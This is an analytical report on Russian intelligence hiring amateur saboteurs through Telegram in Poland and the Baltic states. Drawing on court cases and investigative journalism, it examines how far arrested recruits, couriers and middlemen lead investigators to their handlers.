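The word "disposable" implies that recruits are cheap and know little about whoever hired them, and that the principal therefore loses little when police catch one.

The wages are low. Payments in the first ICCT report ranged from under $10 to more than $10,000, and some Moldovans took jobs for as little as $58. Handlers often start with a small payment for a minor task and raise the pay as the tasks become more serious, so they risk very little on a recruit who turns out to be useless.

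But when amateurs botch a job, their handlers have to arrange another attempt. In September 2024 a network directed by the GRU tried twice to burn the premises of a Lithuanian company that made military equipment for Ukraine. A Spaniard and a man with Spanish and Colombian citizenship made the first attempt. A Russian and a Belarusian then travelled from Spain for the second and could not get the equipment to burn. A Cuban went to inspect the damage, and a Colombian middleman worked from Spain. The operation involved six people, each with a phone and a travel history. In another case in the ICCT update, handlers whose first arsonist had failed posted a bounty for the same house in a white supremacist Telegram group, revealing the target to everyone in the group.

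It is hard to establish how often amateurs fail. Officials told the Financial Times that hiring them gives Russia scale at low cost but sacrifices competence and secrecy, and that the authorities had prevented more attacks than had succeeded. The first ICCT report appears to show the opposite, with 89 attacks carried out and 21 foiled. Its researchers warned that services often keep foiled plots secret, so the officials may be right, but outsiders cannot check. Russia also seems unhappy with the quality of the work. Cabrita-Mendes (2026), in *Atos russos de sabotagem sobem 16% na Europa*, reports growing use of specialised recruits who can handle explosives. They are harder to replace than a teenager hired to spray graffiti, so the first premise fits them less well.

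Schindler notes in Counter Extremism Project's *The European Circle* (2025) that people hired for a single purpose have little understanding of how Russian intelligence is organised in Europe. But police can use a face, a phone number or a second case to compare, and recruits quite often have one of these. Earl's phone, for example, held thousands of messages, far more than he could have remembered. Nine in ten perpetrators act with others, so most arrested recruits can at least name someone else.

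Some recruits have even met the person giving the orders. ICCT describes a common pattern among refugees from Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, in which the first contact came from someone they had known before the war who had stayed behind and was working for the GRU. A refugee recruited this way may know his handler's name, family and old address. In September 2025 Serbian police arrested 11 men over a series of provocations in France and Germany that included leaving pigs' heads outside mosques. The men had reportedly trained in Serbia under a twelfth Serb, who is still at large but whom they can describe.

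Recruits learn more when a handler reuses them. Someone on his fourth job has seen four sets of instructions and probably several payments, and he may have noticed which details stay the same. A handler who wants reliable people has to keep them on longer, which lets them learn more about him.

The campaign has survived many arrests. Incidents linked to Russian intelligence rose 16% in the year to September 2026, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies paper summarised in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). If arrests were crippling the campaign, the number should have fallen. They may still have hindered it, since the rise might have been steeper without them, or Russia may have decided to spend more.

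An arrest does the most damage when it leads investigators to something the principal uses again. The Colombian middleman in Spain belonged to a wider group whose members had carried out arson in Poland and the Czech Republic and plotted attacks in Romania, so an investigation into any one of these could lead to the others. Replacing a middleman like him, or like Mikhailov in the 2024 incendiary parcels case, takes longer than finding another driver. Reusing a handle carries a similar risk. By keeping the name Privet Bot after Earl's arrest, the handler kept his advertising and his readers, but the name also connected the jury's evidence to the journalists' transcript.

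An arrest can also have political consequences for Russia, which depend on where it happens. According to RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, attribution determines which legal and financial measures a government can take, and countries on NATO's eastern flank blame Russia more often and more quickly than many in western Europe. The Leyton judgment shows that prosecutors can prove who gave an order, at least for Wagner and in England. Fakti, citing the German broadcaster ARD, therefore overstates the difficulty when it reports that contact through intermediaries makes it impossible to prove in court that a Russian service gave the order. Riehle also mentions that counterintelligence services learn something about Russian methods from every arrest, which makes the next recruitment harder.

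Overall, the evidence only partly supports calling these agents disposable. Losing one new recruit, hired online by a stranger, does the principal very little harm, but losing someone he has used repeatedly, or who works with a shared middleman, can harm him considerably.

### Design or by-product

Intelligence services practise compartmentation, arranging an operation so that each participant knows only what their task requires. In a strictly compartmented version of the invented van arson, Marek would never have learned Jonas's surname or seen the middleman's face. But an arrested recruit may be able to offer only a username even if nobody planned it that way.

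Schuurman found some support for this using social network analysis, which maps who was in contact with whom. The networks were hierarchical and compartmentalised. Officers appeared to work through handlers and intermediaries, and the networks "seem designed with plausible deniability in mind". The word "seem" is appropriate because a map of this kind contains only the contacts that investigators discovered. If an officer wrote to a recruit and nobody recovered the messages, the missing link would look the same as compartmentation.

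The more ordinary explanation is that the recruit and the handler are strangers. Someone who answers an advert on Telegram does not know who placed it, even if the advertiser does nothing to conceal their identity. Scandinavian gangs, which have no Soviet tradition to draw on, hire teenagers online in much the same way.

What recruits know about one another is one test of the two explanations. A planner who wanted compartmentation throughout the network would keep recruits separate. Privet Bot pressed his recruits to bring in friends, and the ICCT figure of 90% suggests that this is normal. Recruits therefore know a lot about one another but little about the people above them. Hiring strangers and letting them bring friends would produce this pattern, but so would a deliberate plan to protect only intelligence officers. The test therefore rules out only a plan to compartmentalize the whole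 network.

The intermediaries are better evidence that a service means to keep its distance from recruits. They take time and money and garble instructions, so a service would hardly use them unless it wanted that distance. An official told the Financial Times that the GRU wants "some degree of deniability always". But Schuurman also found that careless security by Russian officers sometimes exposed direct links between them and the recruits.

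The most likely reading is that Russian services arranged the distance at the top of the chain, and that the recruits' ignorance at the bottom was a side effect. That ignorance disappears whenever a handler runs short of candidates and turns to someone he used to know.

### What many arrests add up to

Many arrests together might reveal a lot, even if one arrest usually reveals little. Two calculations illustrate how much, using invented numbers because nobody has published real estimates.

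**Illustration 1: how many arrests follow from one.** Suppose each arrest leads on average to R further arrests, and each of those leads on average to R more. Starting from a single arrest, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), provided that R is below 1.

If each arrest leads to R = 0.3 further arrests on average, the total is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 arrests including the first. If R = 0.8, the total is 1/0.2, or 5. The higher R adds only half a further arrest per arrest, but it more than triples the total because each additional person arrested is another source of leads. If R is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and in practice the arrests would continue until police ran out of people to arrest.

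These are averages, and a typical case can look quite different. For example, R would be 0.8 if one arrest in five led to four more and the other four led to none. In that case, 80% of investigations would stop at the first suspect, and a few would bring in large groups. The formula also doesn't measure whether arrests lead up toward the handler. Leyton produced eight defendants, well above the average for R = 0.8, but all of them were below the handler.

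**Illustration 2: the chance that somebody exposes the handler.** Suppose each arrest, independently of all the others, has a chance p of exposing the handler. The chance that a given arrest fails is 1 − p, the chance that n arrests all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each arrest has a 2% chance of exposing the handler (p = 0.02), the chance that at least one of 50 independent arrests (n = 50) does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. On these numbers, a principal would be mistaken to treat each recruit as disposable, because the small risks add up.

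The weak point is the assumption that each arrest succeeds or fails independently. Suppose one handler in fifty is so careless that any of his recruits could expose him, and the other forty-nine never slip. An arrest picked at random has a 2% chance of exposing the handler. But if all fifty arrested recruits worked for the same handler, every arrest would have the same result, so the chance after fifty arrests would still be 2%. Real handlers fall somewhere in between. If each arrest had a 4% chance of exposing the handler for half of all handlers and no chance for the other half, fifty arrests under one handler picked at random would expose him about 44% of the time. When fifty recruits all have the same username and the same empty wallet, the other forty-nine add little to what the first can reveal.

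If the fifty recruits worked for fifty different handlers, the 64% would be the chance of exposing at least one handler. On average, police would identify one and miss the other forty-nine.

The formula can also be too pessimistic when recruits share a handler, provided that investigators compare their evidence. Marek's phone might contain a wallet address, and a recruit in another country might have kept a voice message from the same account. Perhaps neither would identify North22 alone, so each arrest would have a zero chance of success in the formula, but together they might be enough. If the two police forces never exchange files, neither can identify the handler from what it has, and further arrests will not help as long as each new piece of evidence stays in its own country.

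The link between cases can be quite simple once someone looks for it, as with the warehouse fires in London and Madrid. In 2026, public broadcasters from Germany, Lithuania, Spain and the Czech Republic jointly investigated sabotage carried out in 2024 in the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Lithuania. They obtained classified documents, spoke to dozens of investigators, intelligence officials and people connected to the suspects, and tied the attacks to one network, according to Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026).

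## What co-recruits revealed about sabotage cells in Poland and the Baltic states

In 2023 Polish investigators arrested 16 members of a network run by someone calling himself "Andrii" on Telegram, and all 16 confessed. Yet in September 2024, 18 months after the first arrests, the judge who sentenced the last two defendants still described their leader as "an unidentified man named Andrii", according to Babel's *In Poland, a Ukrainian and a Belarusian were convicted of spying*.

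### "Andrii" and the rail network

The network watched the routes that carried Western weapons through Poland to Ukraine, and by March 2023 it was preparing to derail trains. It recruited partly through adverts in Russian-language Telegram channels where Ukrainian refugees looked for work and housing, according to the Washington Post article *Russia recruited operatives online to target weapons crossing Poland* (Miller, Morris and Ilyushina, 2023). Maksym L., a 22-year-old from Poltava, answered an advert that promised money for drawing hashtags.

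Andrii then introduced Maksym L. to 19-year-old Artem A. The two began doing jobs together and brought in friends, according to NGL.media's *Puppets from the Telegram* (2024), a joint investigation by journalists from Ukraine, Latvia, Poland and Estonia. A 16-year-old who called himself "Barbados" also took orders directly from Andrii. Barbados met another teenager, Artur M., in a Telegram dating chat and offered him $20 for every new person he sent. Artur M. found about fifty candidates. He and Barbados became friends and rode scooters around the city together.

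| Member | How they came into it | Some of what they did | Whom they dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maksym L. | Telegram advert | Installed cameras, passed on payments | Artem A., Artur M., Yaroslav B. |
| Artur M. | Dating chat | Bought cameras, found candidates | "Barbados", Maksym L. |
| Yaroslav B. | A friend from Ukraine | Painted graffiti, registered SIM cards | The friend, Maksym L. |
| Maria M. | Probably her boyfriend | Handed out leaflets, lent her bank account | Her boyfriend, Uladzislau P. |

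Recruits started with leaflets, posters and graffiti, and those who sent photos of the finished work got riskier tasks. According to court files cited by Notes from Poland (2023), Andrii offered $5 for a leaflet, $300 to $400 for mounting a camera and up to $10,000 for the derailment, but Polish security officials told Miller and colleagues that even the derailment was worth only several hundred dollars. The money came as cryptocurrency or from bank accounts that officials called untraceable, and some of it reached recruits through other recruits. For example, Andrii paid Yaroslav B. $50 in bitcoin for each of seven pieces of graffiti, through Maksym L.

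Investigators discovered the network after a passer-by noticed a lens among the shrubs beside a railway line. They used data from the camera to work out when someone had installed it, and phone records to see who had been nearby at the time. Within days they had a suspect, who told them about other members and his own handler. An investigator did not say whether this handler was Andrii or a cell leader in Poland. Officials had planned to keep watching the group to learn who commanded it, but they intercepted messages about the derailment and had to act.

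Poland's Internal Security Agency, the ABW, told the Washington Post that the network had a "classic cell structure", with separate cells for surveillance, buying equipment, logistics and operations. Members at the lower levels "did not know each other unless it was necessary". In practice they often had to meet, because the cameras had to get from the shop to the railway line. Recruits left some equipment in hidden places for others to collect, but Artur M. handed his cameras to a stranger in a black hoodie, Maksym L. The two soon travelled to Rzeszów to install a camera near the airport. Andrii could do his whole job by sending messages and cryptocurrency, so his recruits had no occasion to see him.

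Contact between recruits also helped investigators get around deleted messages. In March 2023 Barbados phoned Artur M. and told him to erase everything on Telegram. Artur M. deleted his copy of the chats before ABW officers arrived at his flat that evening, but Maksym L. could still remember the trip to Rzeszów.

### What 16 confessions left out

On 19 December 2023, a court in Lublin sentenced 14 members to between one and six years in prison. PAP's *Ukrainian and Belarusian sentenced in Russian spy case* reports that the court sentenced the other two, Maksym L. and Uladzislau P., separately after they withdrew their guilty pleas.

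The confessions did not identify even all the recruits. ABW's *Kolejne zarzuty w sprawie działalności siatki szpiegowskiej, tzw. „kamerkowców”. Wydano list gończy* put the group at 30 people or more in December 2025. Sixteen had already been convicted, and prosecutors had drawn up charges against eight others, including the alleged founder. Nearly three years after the first arrests, the agency was still trying to identify at least six members, about a fifth of the known group. ABW says the 16 gave extensive accounts that matched the other evidence, so the gaps more likely reflect what members did not know than what they refused to say. This suggests that the cells did limit the damage from the arrests.

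Investigators eventually identified Andrii as Mikhail Mirgorodsky, a 28-year-old Russian. Prosecutors have charged him with setting up and leading the group, according to Notes from Poland (2025). ABW describes him as a mathematician living near Moscow who ran the group's Telegram accounts and helped the FSB set up and operate cryptocurrency wallets. His aliases included Pink, Gabriel, Kuchinsky, Andrzej and Andriy, according to UNN's *In Poland, a Russian led a spy network of 30 people*. Members who compared notes could therefore have mistaken him for five different handlers.

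According to Let's Learn's *Poland issues warrant for alleged Russian spy*, Mirgorodsky has never entered Poland or any other Schengen country. He is in Russia, and prosecutors have not been able to question him, so no court has tested the allegations. The Lublin court approved his detention in August 2025, 29 months after the first arrests. ABW has not explained how it found him. The 16 had confessed by November 2023, so the evidence that led to him probably came from elsewhere. The accounts and wallets he allegedly managed are obvious candidates, though a suspect found later may also have helped.

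The members were no better able to say which Russian agency they had worked for, though some had guessed that the money came from Moscow. In 2023 the Polish authorities believed it was the GRU, but ABW now says the FSB commissioned and paid for the group.

### The fires in Vilnius and Warsaw

Late on 8 May 2024 or shortly after midnight, a device planted in an IKEA store in Vilnius started a fire that caused about €485,000 in damage but hurt nobody. On 12 May, a much larger fire destroyed Marywilska 44, a Warsaw shopping centre with 1,400 shops and service points. Investigators could connect the two fires largely because of Daniil Bardadym, a 17-year-old from Kherson in Ukraine.

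Bardadym had moved to Poland after the invasion. Investigators say he and another person met secretly there and agreed to attack shopping centres, according to Newsday (2025). The two were promised €10,000 and a BMW but received neither, according to The Insider's *Lithuania convicts 18-year old Ukrainian for IKEA arson ordered by Russian intelligence* (2025). They kept in touch with their handlers through the messaging apps Telegram and Zangi.

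Polish prosecutors, who call Bardadym "Daniil B." under the country's privacy rules, set out his movements in an indictment reported in MILMAG's *Defence & Space*. He began scouting large shops in Lithuania on 20 April, went to Warsaw, and returned to Lithuania with Oleksandr H., who is accused of building the device with him. After the fire, both men went back to Warsaw. On 11 May a man in Russia, Oleksandr V., told Bardadym to go to Marywilska 44 and film the fire there. The order gave the exact time the fire would start, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two Ukrainians accused of involvement in arson attack on shopping centre*. Bardadym filmed it and sent Oleksandr V. the recording.

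This is strong evidence that the same people were behind both fires, because someone directing the IKEA arsonist knew in advance when the shopping centre would burn. But Bardadym only had to turn up with a camera, so he did not need to know who would light the second fire.

Lithuanian police arrested him on 13 May near Panevėžys, on a bus to Riga. He had gone back to Vilnius for a bag of explosives and detonators, and prosecutors say he planned to burn an IKEA store in Riga using devices prepared earlier. The bag therefore linked an earlier fire to the planned one. It could also lead investigators to anyone who had supplied or stored its contents.

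The people who provided transport and helped afterwards linked the cases even more firmly. Prosecutors accuse Vitalii K. of arranging transport for the Vilnius arsonists and parts of their device, and of hiding vehicles and organising an escape after the fires. In September 2025 a Warsaw court convicted two other men, Serhii R. and Pavlo T., of obstructing the investigations into both fires by helping Serhii Chalyi leave Poland. People who provide transport or lodging may help several operatives in turn, while an arsonist may know only about the fire he set.

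Serhii R. and Pavlo T. helped Chalyi between 13 and 17 May, starting on the day of Bardadym's arrest. The timing may be a coincidence, but people who work together notice when one of them stops answering, so what an arrested recruit knows about where the others are may be out of date within days.

Prosecutors accuse Chalyi and Oleksandr Varyvoda, apparently the Oleksandr V. who gave the filming order, of directing the group. Both remain at large, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland files charges over Russian-linked arson campaign targeting retail stores* (2026). Investigators got further up this chain than they had from confessions alone in the rail case. Chalyi was easier to trace than a man who had only sent messages, because he had been in Poland and needed help to get out.

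The arsonists who set fire to Marywilska 44 have been harder to find. Investigators spent 121 days examining the ruins and questioned more than 70 witnesses and 530 victims. A year after the fire, the Polish justice and interior ministers announced in *Wspólne oświadczenie Ministra Sprawiedliwości* that an identified person in Russia had organised and directed the arson (Bodnar and Siemoniak, 2025). They added that some of the perpetrators were in custody and that the authorities had identified the rest.

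In April 2026, however, a spokesman for the prosecutors said they had identified neither the direct arsonist nor the "direct ordering party" (Koper, 2026, *Three men face trial in Poland over alleged Russia‑linked arson attacks*). I trust this later, narrower statement more, because prosecutors have to prove what they allege. The ministers may have been right about a coordinator in Russia, since he need not have ordered the fire himself, but they seem to have been too confident about the arsonist. Some reports said that Bardadym's accomplice was arrested after burning the shopping centre, but the indictment does not accuse Oleksandr H. of that.

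The evidence is vaguer about who was above the organisers. Militarnyi's *Lithuanian Prosecutor’s Office Confirms Russia’s Involvement in Arson Attacks* reports that Lithuanian prosecutors blame Russian military intelligence for the IKEA fire and say a long chain of intermediaries connected the intelligence service to the arsonists.

### What Bardadym got for cooperating

Bardadym pleaded guilty and, according to his defence, cooperated with the authorities. His lawyer asked the court to apply Article 39(1) of the Lithuanian Criminal Code, as reported in LRT's *Lawyer seeks exemption from criminal liability for Ikea Vilnius arson suspect* (2025). This provision allows a court to free from criminal liability someone who confesses to taking part in an organised crime group and helps to uncover its activities.

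The prosecutor asked for four years. Because Bardadym had admitted his guilt, the court could use a shortened procedure that reduces a sentence by a third (Perminas, 2025, *Prosecutors seek four-year jail term for Ukrainian over Vilnius Ikea arson attack*). On 24 November 2025 the court sentenced him to three years and four months for a terrorist act in Vilnius and an attempted one in Šiauliai (The Moscow Times, 2025, *Lithuania Jails Ukrainian for Carrying Out Arson Attack Blamed on Russia*). The sentence equals five years less a third, so the judge may have started from five.

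The court did not exempt him, but his information may still have been useful. The trial took place behind closed doors, and a judge could value his help and still think that planting a bomb in a shop deserved prison.

His cooperation in Lithuania did not spare him charges in Poland either. Polish prosecutors indicted him in March 2026 over the Vilnius fire, the filming at Marywilska and the Riga plan, and he faces a possible life sentence. Prosecutors from several countries had set up a joint investigation team in August 2024 to share evidence. Such teams help connect cases, as the two fires show, but they also give a recruit a reason to hold back, because describing what his group did in three countries may mean confessing to crimes in all three.

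### The Latvian chain below "Alexander"

NGL.media reports that Latvian investigators followed a chain of recruits and middlemen up to a man whom none of those in custody had met. In May 2022 a woman in the village of Rembate found a rolled-up piece of paper that a visitor had dropped near her house. It was headed "Mission, Lielvarde military airfield" and listed what to photograph. The visitor had copied his instructions by hand because Telegram was set to delete them.

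The note also mentioned a rented Canon camera. The rental company had kept a copy of the customer's identity document, which showed that he was Sergejs Hodonovičs, aged 21. Under questioning, Hodonovičs described a man called "Green", who had first hired him to paint graffiti in Tallinn, and a teenager he called "Maliuk", who had travelled on the same bus with the paint. Investigators later identified Green as a man named Gleb and Maliuk as Ivans Tarabanovs, who had also set fire to a military building in Kyiv a month before the invasion.

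Gleb was only another recruiter and did not know the client personally. The payments were a more useful lead. Several payments to Hodonovičs came from the bank account of a naval school student who had no part in the plot but had lent his card to a classmate, Martins Griķis, aged 20 and known in the network as "MOT". Griķis received cryptocurrency from a client called "Alexander", turned it into euros through other students' accounts, and paid the recruits. The payments led to him because the account holders knew him.

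Griķis had never met Alexander, only spoken to him on the phone, but he could say more about him than most recruits can about a handler. Alexander was often drunk, and once said that his real name was Vadym and that he was a 25-year-old cook from Dnipro in Ukraine. He may have let the truth slip while drunk, or it may have been a cover story. Alexander had a copy of Griķis's passport, but Griķis had no way to check what Alexander had told him.

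A Latvian court sentenced Griķis to three years and Hodonovičs to two years and eight months. Both had confessed to spying for the Russian secret services. Tarabanovs testified that he had not known of Alexander's connection to them. Latvia's security service says Alexander was linked to the GRU, but the case materials contained no evidence confirming this. The head of the service thinks Alexander may be someone recruited to find middlemen abroad rather than an intelligence officer. The confessions therefore show whom the two men thought they were working for, but not who employed Alexander.

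### Recruits who met and a recruit who worked alone

The suspect in the April 2024 fire at an OBI hardware store in Warsaw, by contrast, seems to have had no partners. Stepan K., a Belarusian, is accused of planting the device that caused more than 3.5 million zlotys of damage. He was initially alleged to belong to a group, but the authorities later said that he had acted alone, Polskie Radio reported. Prosecutors included him in the same indictment as Bardadym but did not charge him with belonging to the group that burned IKEA.

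As far as the charges show, Stepan K. had no driver or accomplice he could identify. But he filmed the attack, and some of the footage appeared on Russian propaganda websites. Even without a co-recruit, this is evidence that he was connected to someone in Russia. A lone recruit may therefore reveal as much about the handler as a member of a large cell, but much less about who else is planning attacks.

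In the earlier illustrations, R was the number of further arrests and p was the chance of exposing the handler. Recruits who meet one another raise R, but they barely raise p if they all know the handler only as "Andrii". That chance is higher when someone in the group has met the next person up, or has handled money that came through a real person's bank account, as in Latvia.

It is also harder to arrest a whole group before any member can warn the others or flee. Barbados had time to warn Artur M., and Chalyi had time to leave Poland. Someone who works alone has no partners to warn if police arrest him, though his handler may still notice that he has stopped replying.

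ABW reported in May 2026 that Russia was moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Arresting a member of such a network could lead investigators to more people than arresting a lone arsonist. But professionals are less likely than Maksym L. and Artem A. to recruit their friends, and they may be better at keeping quiet.

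## How investigators got past the couriers of the 2024 incendiary parcels

On 19 July 2024 someone sent four parcels from Vilnius, two to Britain through DHL and two to Poland through DPD. Each held an incendiary device, and three caught fire within three days. By March 2026 investigators from five countries had identified 22 suspects, some of whom had allegedly directed the couriers from abroad. British police had not publicly identified anyone that far above Dylan Earl, even though he probably knew more than several of the couriers did.

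### Four parcels and three fires

The first parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport early on 20 July, just before workers were due to load it onto a cargo plane that was running late. Philippe Bauer, a DHL security director, later told a Vilnius court that the plane should have left at 5.30 and that the device went off at 5.43, according to BNS's *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026). The second parcel burned in a DPD lorry in Poland on 21 July, and the third in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham about a day later. The fourth was faulty, and Polish officers seized it intact. Prosecutors put the damage at nearly €400,000 in Britain, €126,000 in Germany and almost €62,000 in Poland.

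Sending the devices by courier kept the senders far from the fires, but it also meant that a company logged the parcels' journey. DHL records each parcel's exact position in a container, so once investigators knew where a fire had started, they could look up which of the container's 140 parcels had been there. DHL found that both of the incendiary parcels it had carried came from Vilnius, and told Lithuania.

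### What each courier had to know

There is no such log for the weeks before 19 July. The fullest account is *Crossing NATO Lines* (Flis, Gielewska and colleagues, September 2025), a joint investigation by journalists from Poland, the Baltic states and The Insider. The journalists used documents and spoke to Western intelligence officers and people close to the suspects. The table follows their account, but its last column is inferred from each man's task, and he may have known more.

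| Date in 2024 | What allegedly happened | What the task required him to know |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Someone sent a package from Narva, in Estonia, to Riga | An address |
| 27 June | Vasilijs Kovacs, a Ukrainian living in Latvia, drove it to Vilnius and left it in his unlocked car | Where to collect it and where to take it |
| 27–28 June | Vyacheslav Chebanenko, a Ukrainian, took it from the car to a rented flat and made four parcels of it | The car, the flat and the contents |
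| Late June | Aleksandras Šuranovas, a Lithuanian, was supposed to post the parcels but could not find the flat | The flat and the four destinations |
| Early July | Chebanenko moved the parcels to Kaunas, where Vladislav Barkov, another Ukrainian, fetched them and left for Poland | The place in Kaunas |
| 12 July | The package came back to Riga on a coach from Moldova, and a retired sailor's stepson met it | The coach |
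| 17 July | Kovacs drove it to Vilnius again, and Barkov took it on to a garage in Kaunas | The meeting place and the garage |
| 17–19 July | Vladyslav Derkavets, a Ukrainian, took it to a hotel in Vilnius and repacked it as four parcels | The garage, the hotel and the contents |
| 19 July | Šuranovas posted the parcels under a false name | Where to find them and where to send them |

Lithuanian prosecutors describe the same method in a statement published by VSD, the country's State Security Department. The organisers assigned the carrying, hiding, handing over and arming to different and "mostly unrelated" people. Chebanenko could take a package out of a parked Toyota without meeting its driver. Flis and colleagues think he probably did not know Kovacs, though LRT's *How Vilnius became the hub of GRU's parcel bomb plot* (2025), a summary of the same investigation, calls Kovacs his associate.

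Daniil Jencius, a young man with Russian and Lithuanian citizenship, told the court he had advertised online that he could carry things between Lithuania and Russia, according to BNS. A man calling himself Tomas answered, met him in Kaliningrad and paid him to hide SIM cards in Kaunas. Jencius was supposed to bury them in a cemetery but couldn't find the right grave, so he got new instructions by phone and buried them at the zoo. On another trip he picked up a bag of creams, sex toys and other items from a warehouse, wiped everything clean, sent Tomas a photo and left the bag in bushes in a park. He earned 50,000 roubles, about €500, for each of these trips.

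Jencius says he told investigators everything he knew. The prosecutor, Šarūnas Astrauskas, told BNS that the creams were connected with the fires but that the investigation had not established what the SIM cards were for. Someone who hides an object for a stranger to find can be completely honest and still be unable to explain its purpose. But Jencius had met Tomas in person at least twice, so he could describe him, whereas Earl could not describe Privet Bot.

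The separation also broke down when things went wrong. After Šuranovas got lost in a newly built apartment complex, the package travelled for another three weeks and crossed at least five borders. The second attempt brought in Barkov, Derkavets, the retired sailor and his stepson, which gave police more people to find. It also relied on Kovacs and Šuranovas again. Kovacs was more suspicious the second time and at first refused, a relative of his told the journalists.

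In September 2025 Flis and colleagues did not know who had sent the package from Narva. Prosecutors have since charged Eldar Salmanov, a Russian living in Estonia. His partner, who lives in Narva, testified that an acquaintance from Russia had asked him to send a parcel to Latvia (The Baltic Times, *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments*, 2026). She said she had only paid the postage and thought the acquaintance had probably sent the parcel himself. If that is true, the Narva package can be traced to someone in Russia whom the couple knew personally.

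### How the inquiry moved upward

The evidence was spread across several countries. The parcels had been posted in Lithuania, and Germany had the burnt container, Britain the warehouse, and Poland the intact device. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together, set up and paid for a joint investigation team of German, Lithuanian, Dutch, Polish and British authorities, according to its *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026). Estonia, Latvia, the United States, Canada and the EU police agency Europol helped from outside the team.

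By comparing cases, the team soon established that someone had sent two test parcels to the United States and Canada, which helped investigators find two more in Amsterdam with the same destinations. Flis and colleagues report that the test parcels came from Warsaw and contained no explosives, and that Chebanenko is a suspect in that operation too, along with a Russian named Alexander Bezrukavyi. Chebanenko connects the test parcels to the Vilnius case. Without that connection, police investigating the test parcels would have had only a strange but harmless shipment, and police in Vilnius would have had only a man who took a package out of a car.

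Šuranovas also allegedly connects the parcels to the Vilnius IKEA fire. Flis and colleagues write that he supplied the explosives found on Daniil Bardadym, the teenager arrested on a bus to Riga after the fire, and that they were the same kind as those in the parcels. LRT cites law enforcement for Šuranovas's link to the IKEA and Marywilska fires. Bardadym had been in custody for two months when the parcels were sent. Perhaps he had collected the explosives from a hiding place and could not name the supplier, or perhaps police learned the name too late. Either way, his arrest did not stop the supplier from taking part in the next operation.

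The prosecutors' own statement about the overlap is official but less specific. They say several coordinators of the parcel plot also have links to the IKEA fire.

Flis and colleagues also describe a July 2024 fire at a Leroy Merlin DIY store in Łódź, Poland, which local media had blamed on badly stored plant-protection products. The journalists report that prosecutors now treat it as arson and as part of the parcel case, and that one of the parcel couriers took part. Without his link to both cases, the fire might still be considered an accident.

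Investigators also carried out more than 30 searches in Lithuania, Poland, Latvia and Estonia and seized explosives they suspect were meant for other attacks. Nobody has publicly explained which piece of evidence first led investigators from a courier to the people giving orders. The couriers' phones are the most likely source, since several of these men allegedly took instructions over Telegram.

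### "Jarik" and "Warrior"

Chebanenko and Barkov allegedly worked for a Telegram account called "Jarik Deppa". Flis and colleagues, together with The Insider, identified the man behind it as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a 37-year-old Russian from the Rostov region. When Šuranovas got lost, Mikhailov apparently called off the first attempt and sent Chebanenko back to the flat to make the devices safe. LRT reports that Lithuania has issued an international warrant for Mikhailov, so the authorities there suspect him too. But the published link between him and the account comes from journalists, and no court has tested it.

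The journalists infer that Russian intelligence probably recruited Mikhailov in 2022 in return for help with his legal problems. The FSB had wanted him since at least 2015 for smuggling weapons, explosives or radioactive materials, but stopped looking for him that year. They describe him as a kind of middle manager on contract with the GRU. The dates fit, but the FSB may have had other reasons to stop looking for him, and LRT cites unnamed European security sources for the claim that he was recruited.

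Unnamed sources in European services also told Flis and colleagues that Mikhailov had a part in the IKEA fire, the Marywilska fire and the test shipment. This is less consistent with what Polish prosecutors have made public, because they accuse Serhii Chalyi and Oleksandr Varyvoda of directing the group behind the two fires. Nasz Dziennik's *Warszawa/ Trwa rozprawa w procesie o podpalenie m.in. hali przy ul. Marywilskiej* (2026) does not include Mikhailov in its list of members of that group. He could have been a level above Chalyi and Varyvoda, or his case could be in a separate Polish file. The journalists also write that Bardadym set both fires, but according to the later indictment he only filmed the one in Warsaw. Their account of the links between operations therefore calls for some caution.

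There is less evidence about who directed Mikhailov. According to Flis and colleagues, he took his orders from another Telegram account, "Warrior", whose user also directed two of the saboteurs himself. One was Derkavets, who had earlier found work on Telegram withdrawing cash for fraudsters and had already been through a Polish court for it. Warrior's user gave up some protection by dealing with Derkavets directly. If all the orders had gone through Mikhailov, only he would have had Warrior's messages, but they may also have been on the phone of a courier whom Polish police could arrest.

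The journalists' sources in European services say that someone in the Special Tasks Department at GRU headquarters in Moscow runs the Warrior account. The GRU reportedly created the department about a year after the invasion of Ukraine to organise sabotage in the West. Flis and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that the department absorbed Unit 29155, which was behind the attempt to kill the former Russian officer Sergei Skripal. They also cite the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which linked two of the department's officers, Denis Smolyaninov and Vladimir Lipchenko, to the parcels. They do not say that either officer wrote as Warrior.

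As with Privet Bot, the handle Warrior has been linked to an organisation but not to a person. Privet Bot's link to Wagner rested on public adverts, whereas the only public support for Warrior's link is the word of anonymous officials. They may well have intercepted messages or equally good evidence, and sound reasons to keep it secret, but outsiders can't check.

### The former submariners

The package did not reach Vilnius through Telegram recruits alone. Part of the route depended on a favour between old friends.

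Andrei Baburov, a businessman in St Petersburg, gave his version of events to Re:Baltica, the Latvian partner in the investigation. Decades ago he served on a Soviet submarine with Alexander Miroshnikov, Nikolai Zagorodny and Aleksandr Kacers, the retired sailor whose stepson later met the coach. Baburov says Zagorodny called him in the early summer of 2024 with a request from Miroshnikov, their former superior. Miroshnikov had supposedly sent massage cushions to relatives in Riga, who had left before they could collect them, and someone had to take the package to Vilnius. Baburov asked Kovacs, whose son is his godson.

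Most of this account comes from a man wanted by Lithuanian police for organising sabotage. Zagorodny's wife confirmed the story, but Zagorodny has had a stroke and reportedly cannot speak. Miroshnikov died of cancer in early 2025, so attributing the idea to him would suit everyone involved who is still alive.

Kovacs's testimony supports some of it. He told the Vilnius court that an acquaintance had asked him to collect a parcel from a locker in Riga and take it to Vilnius, and that he did it unpaid. Investigators also found a copy of Baburov's passport on Kovacs's phone, which Kovacs said was there for technical or administrative reasons. The copy is better evidence that the two men were connected than either man's word, but it doesn't show what Baburov knew about the parcel's contents.

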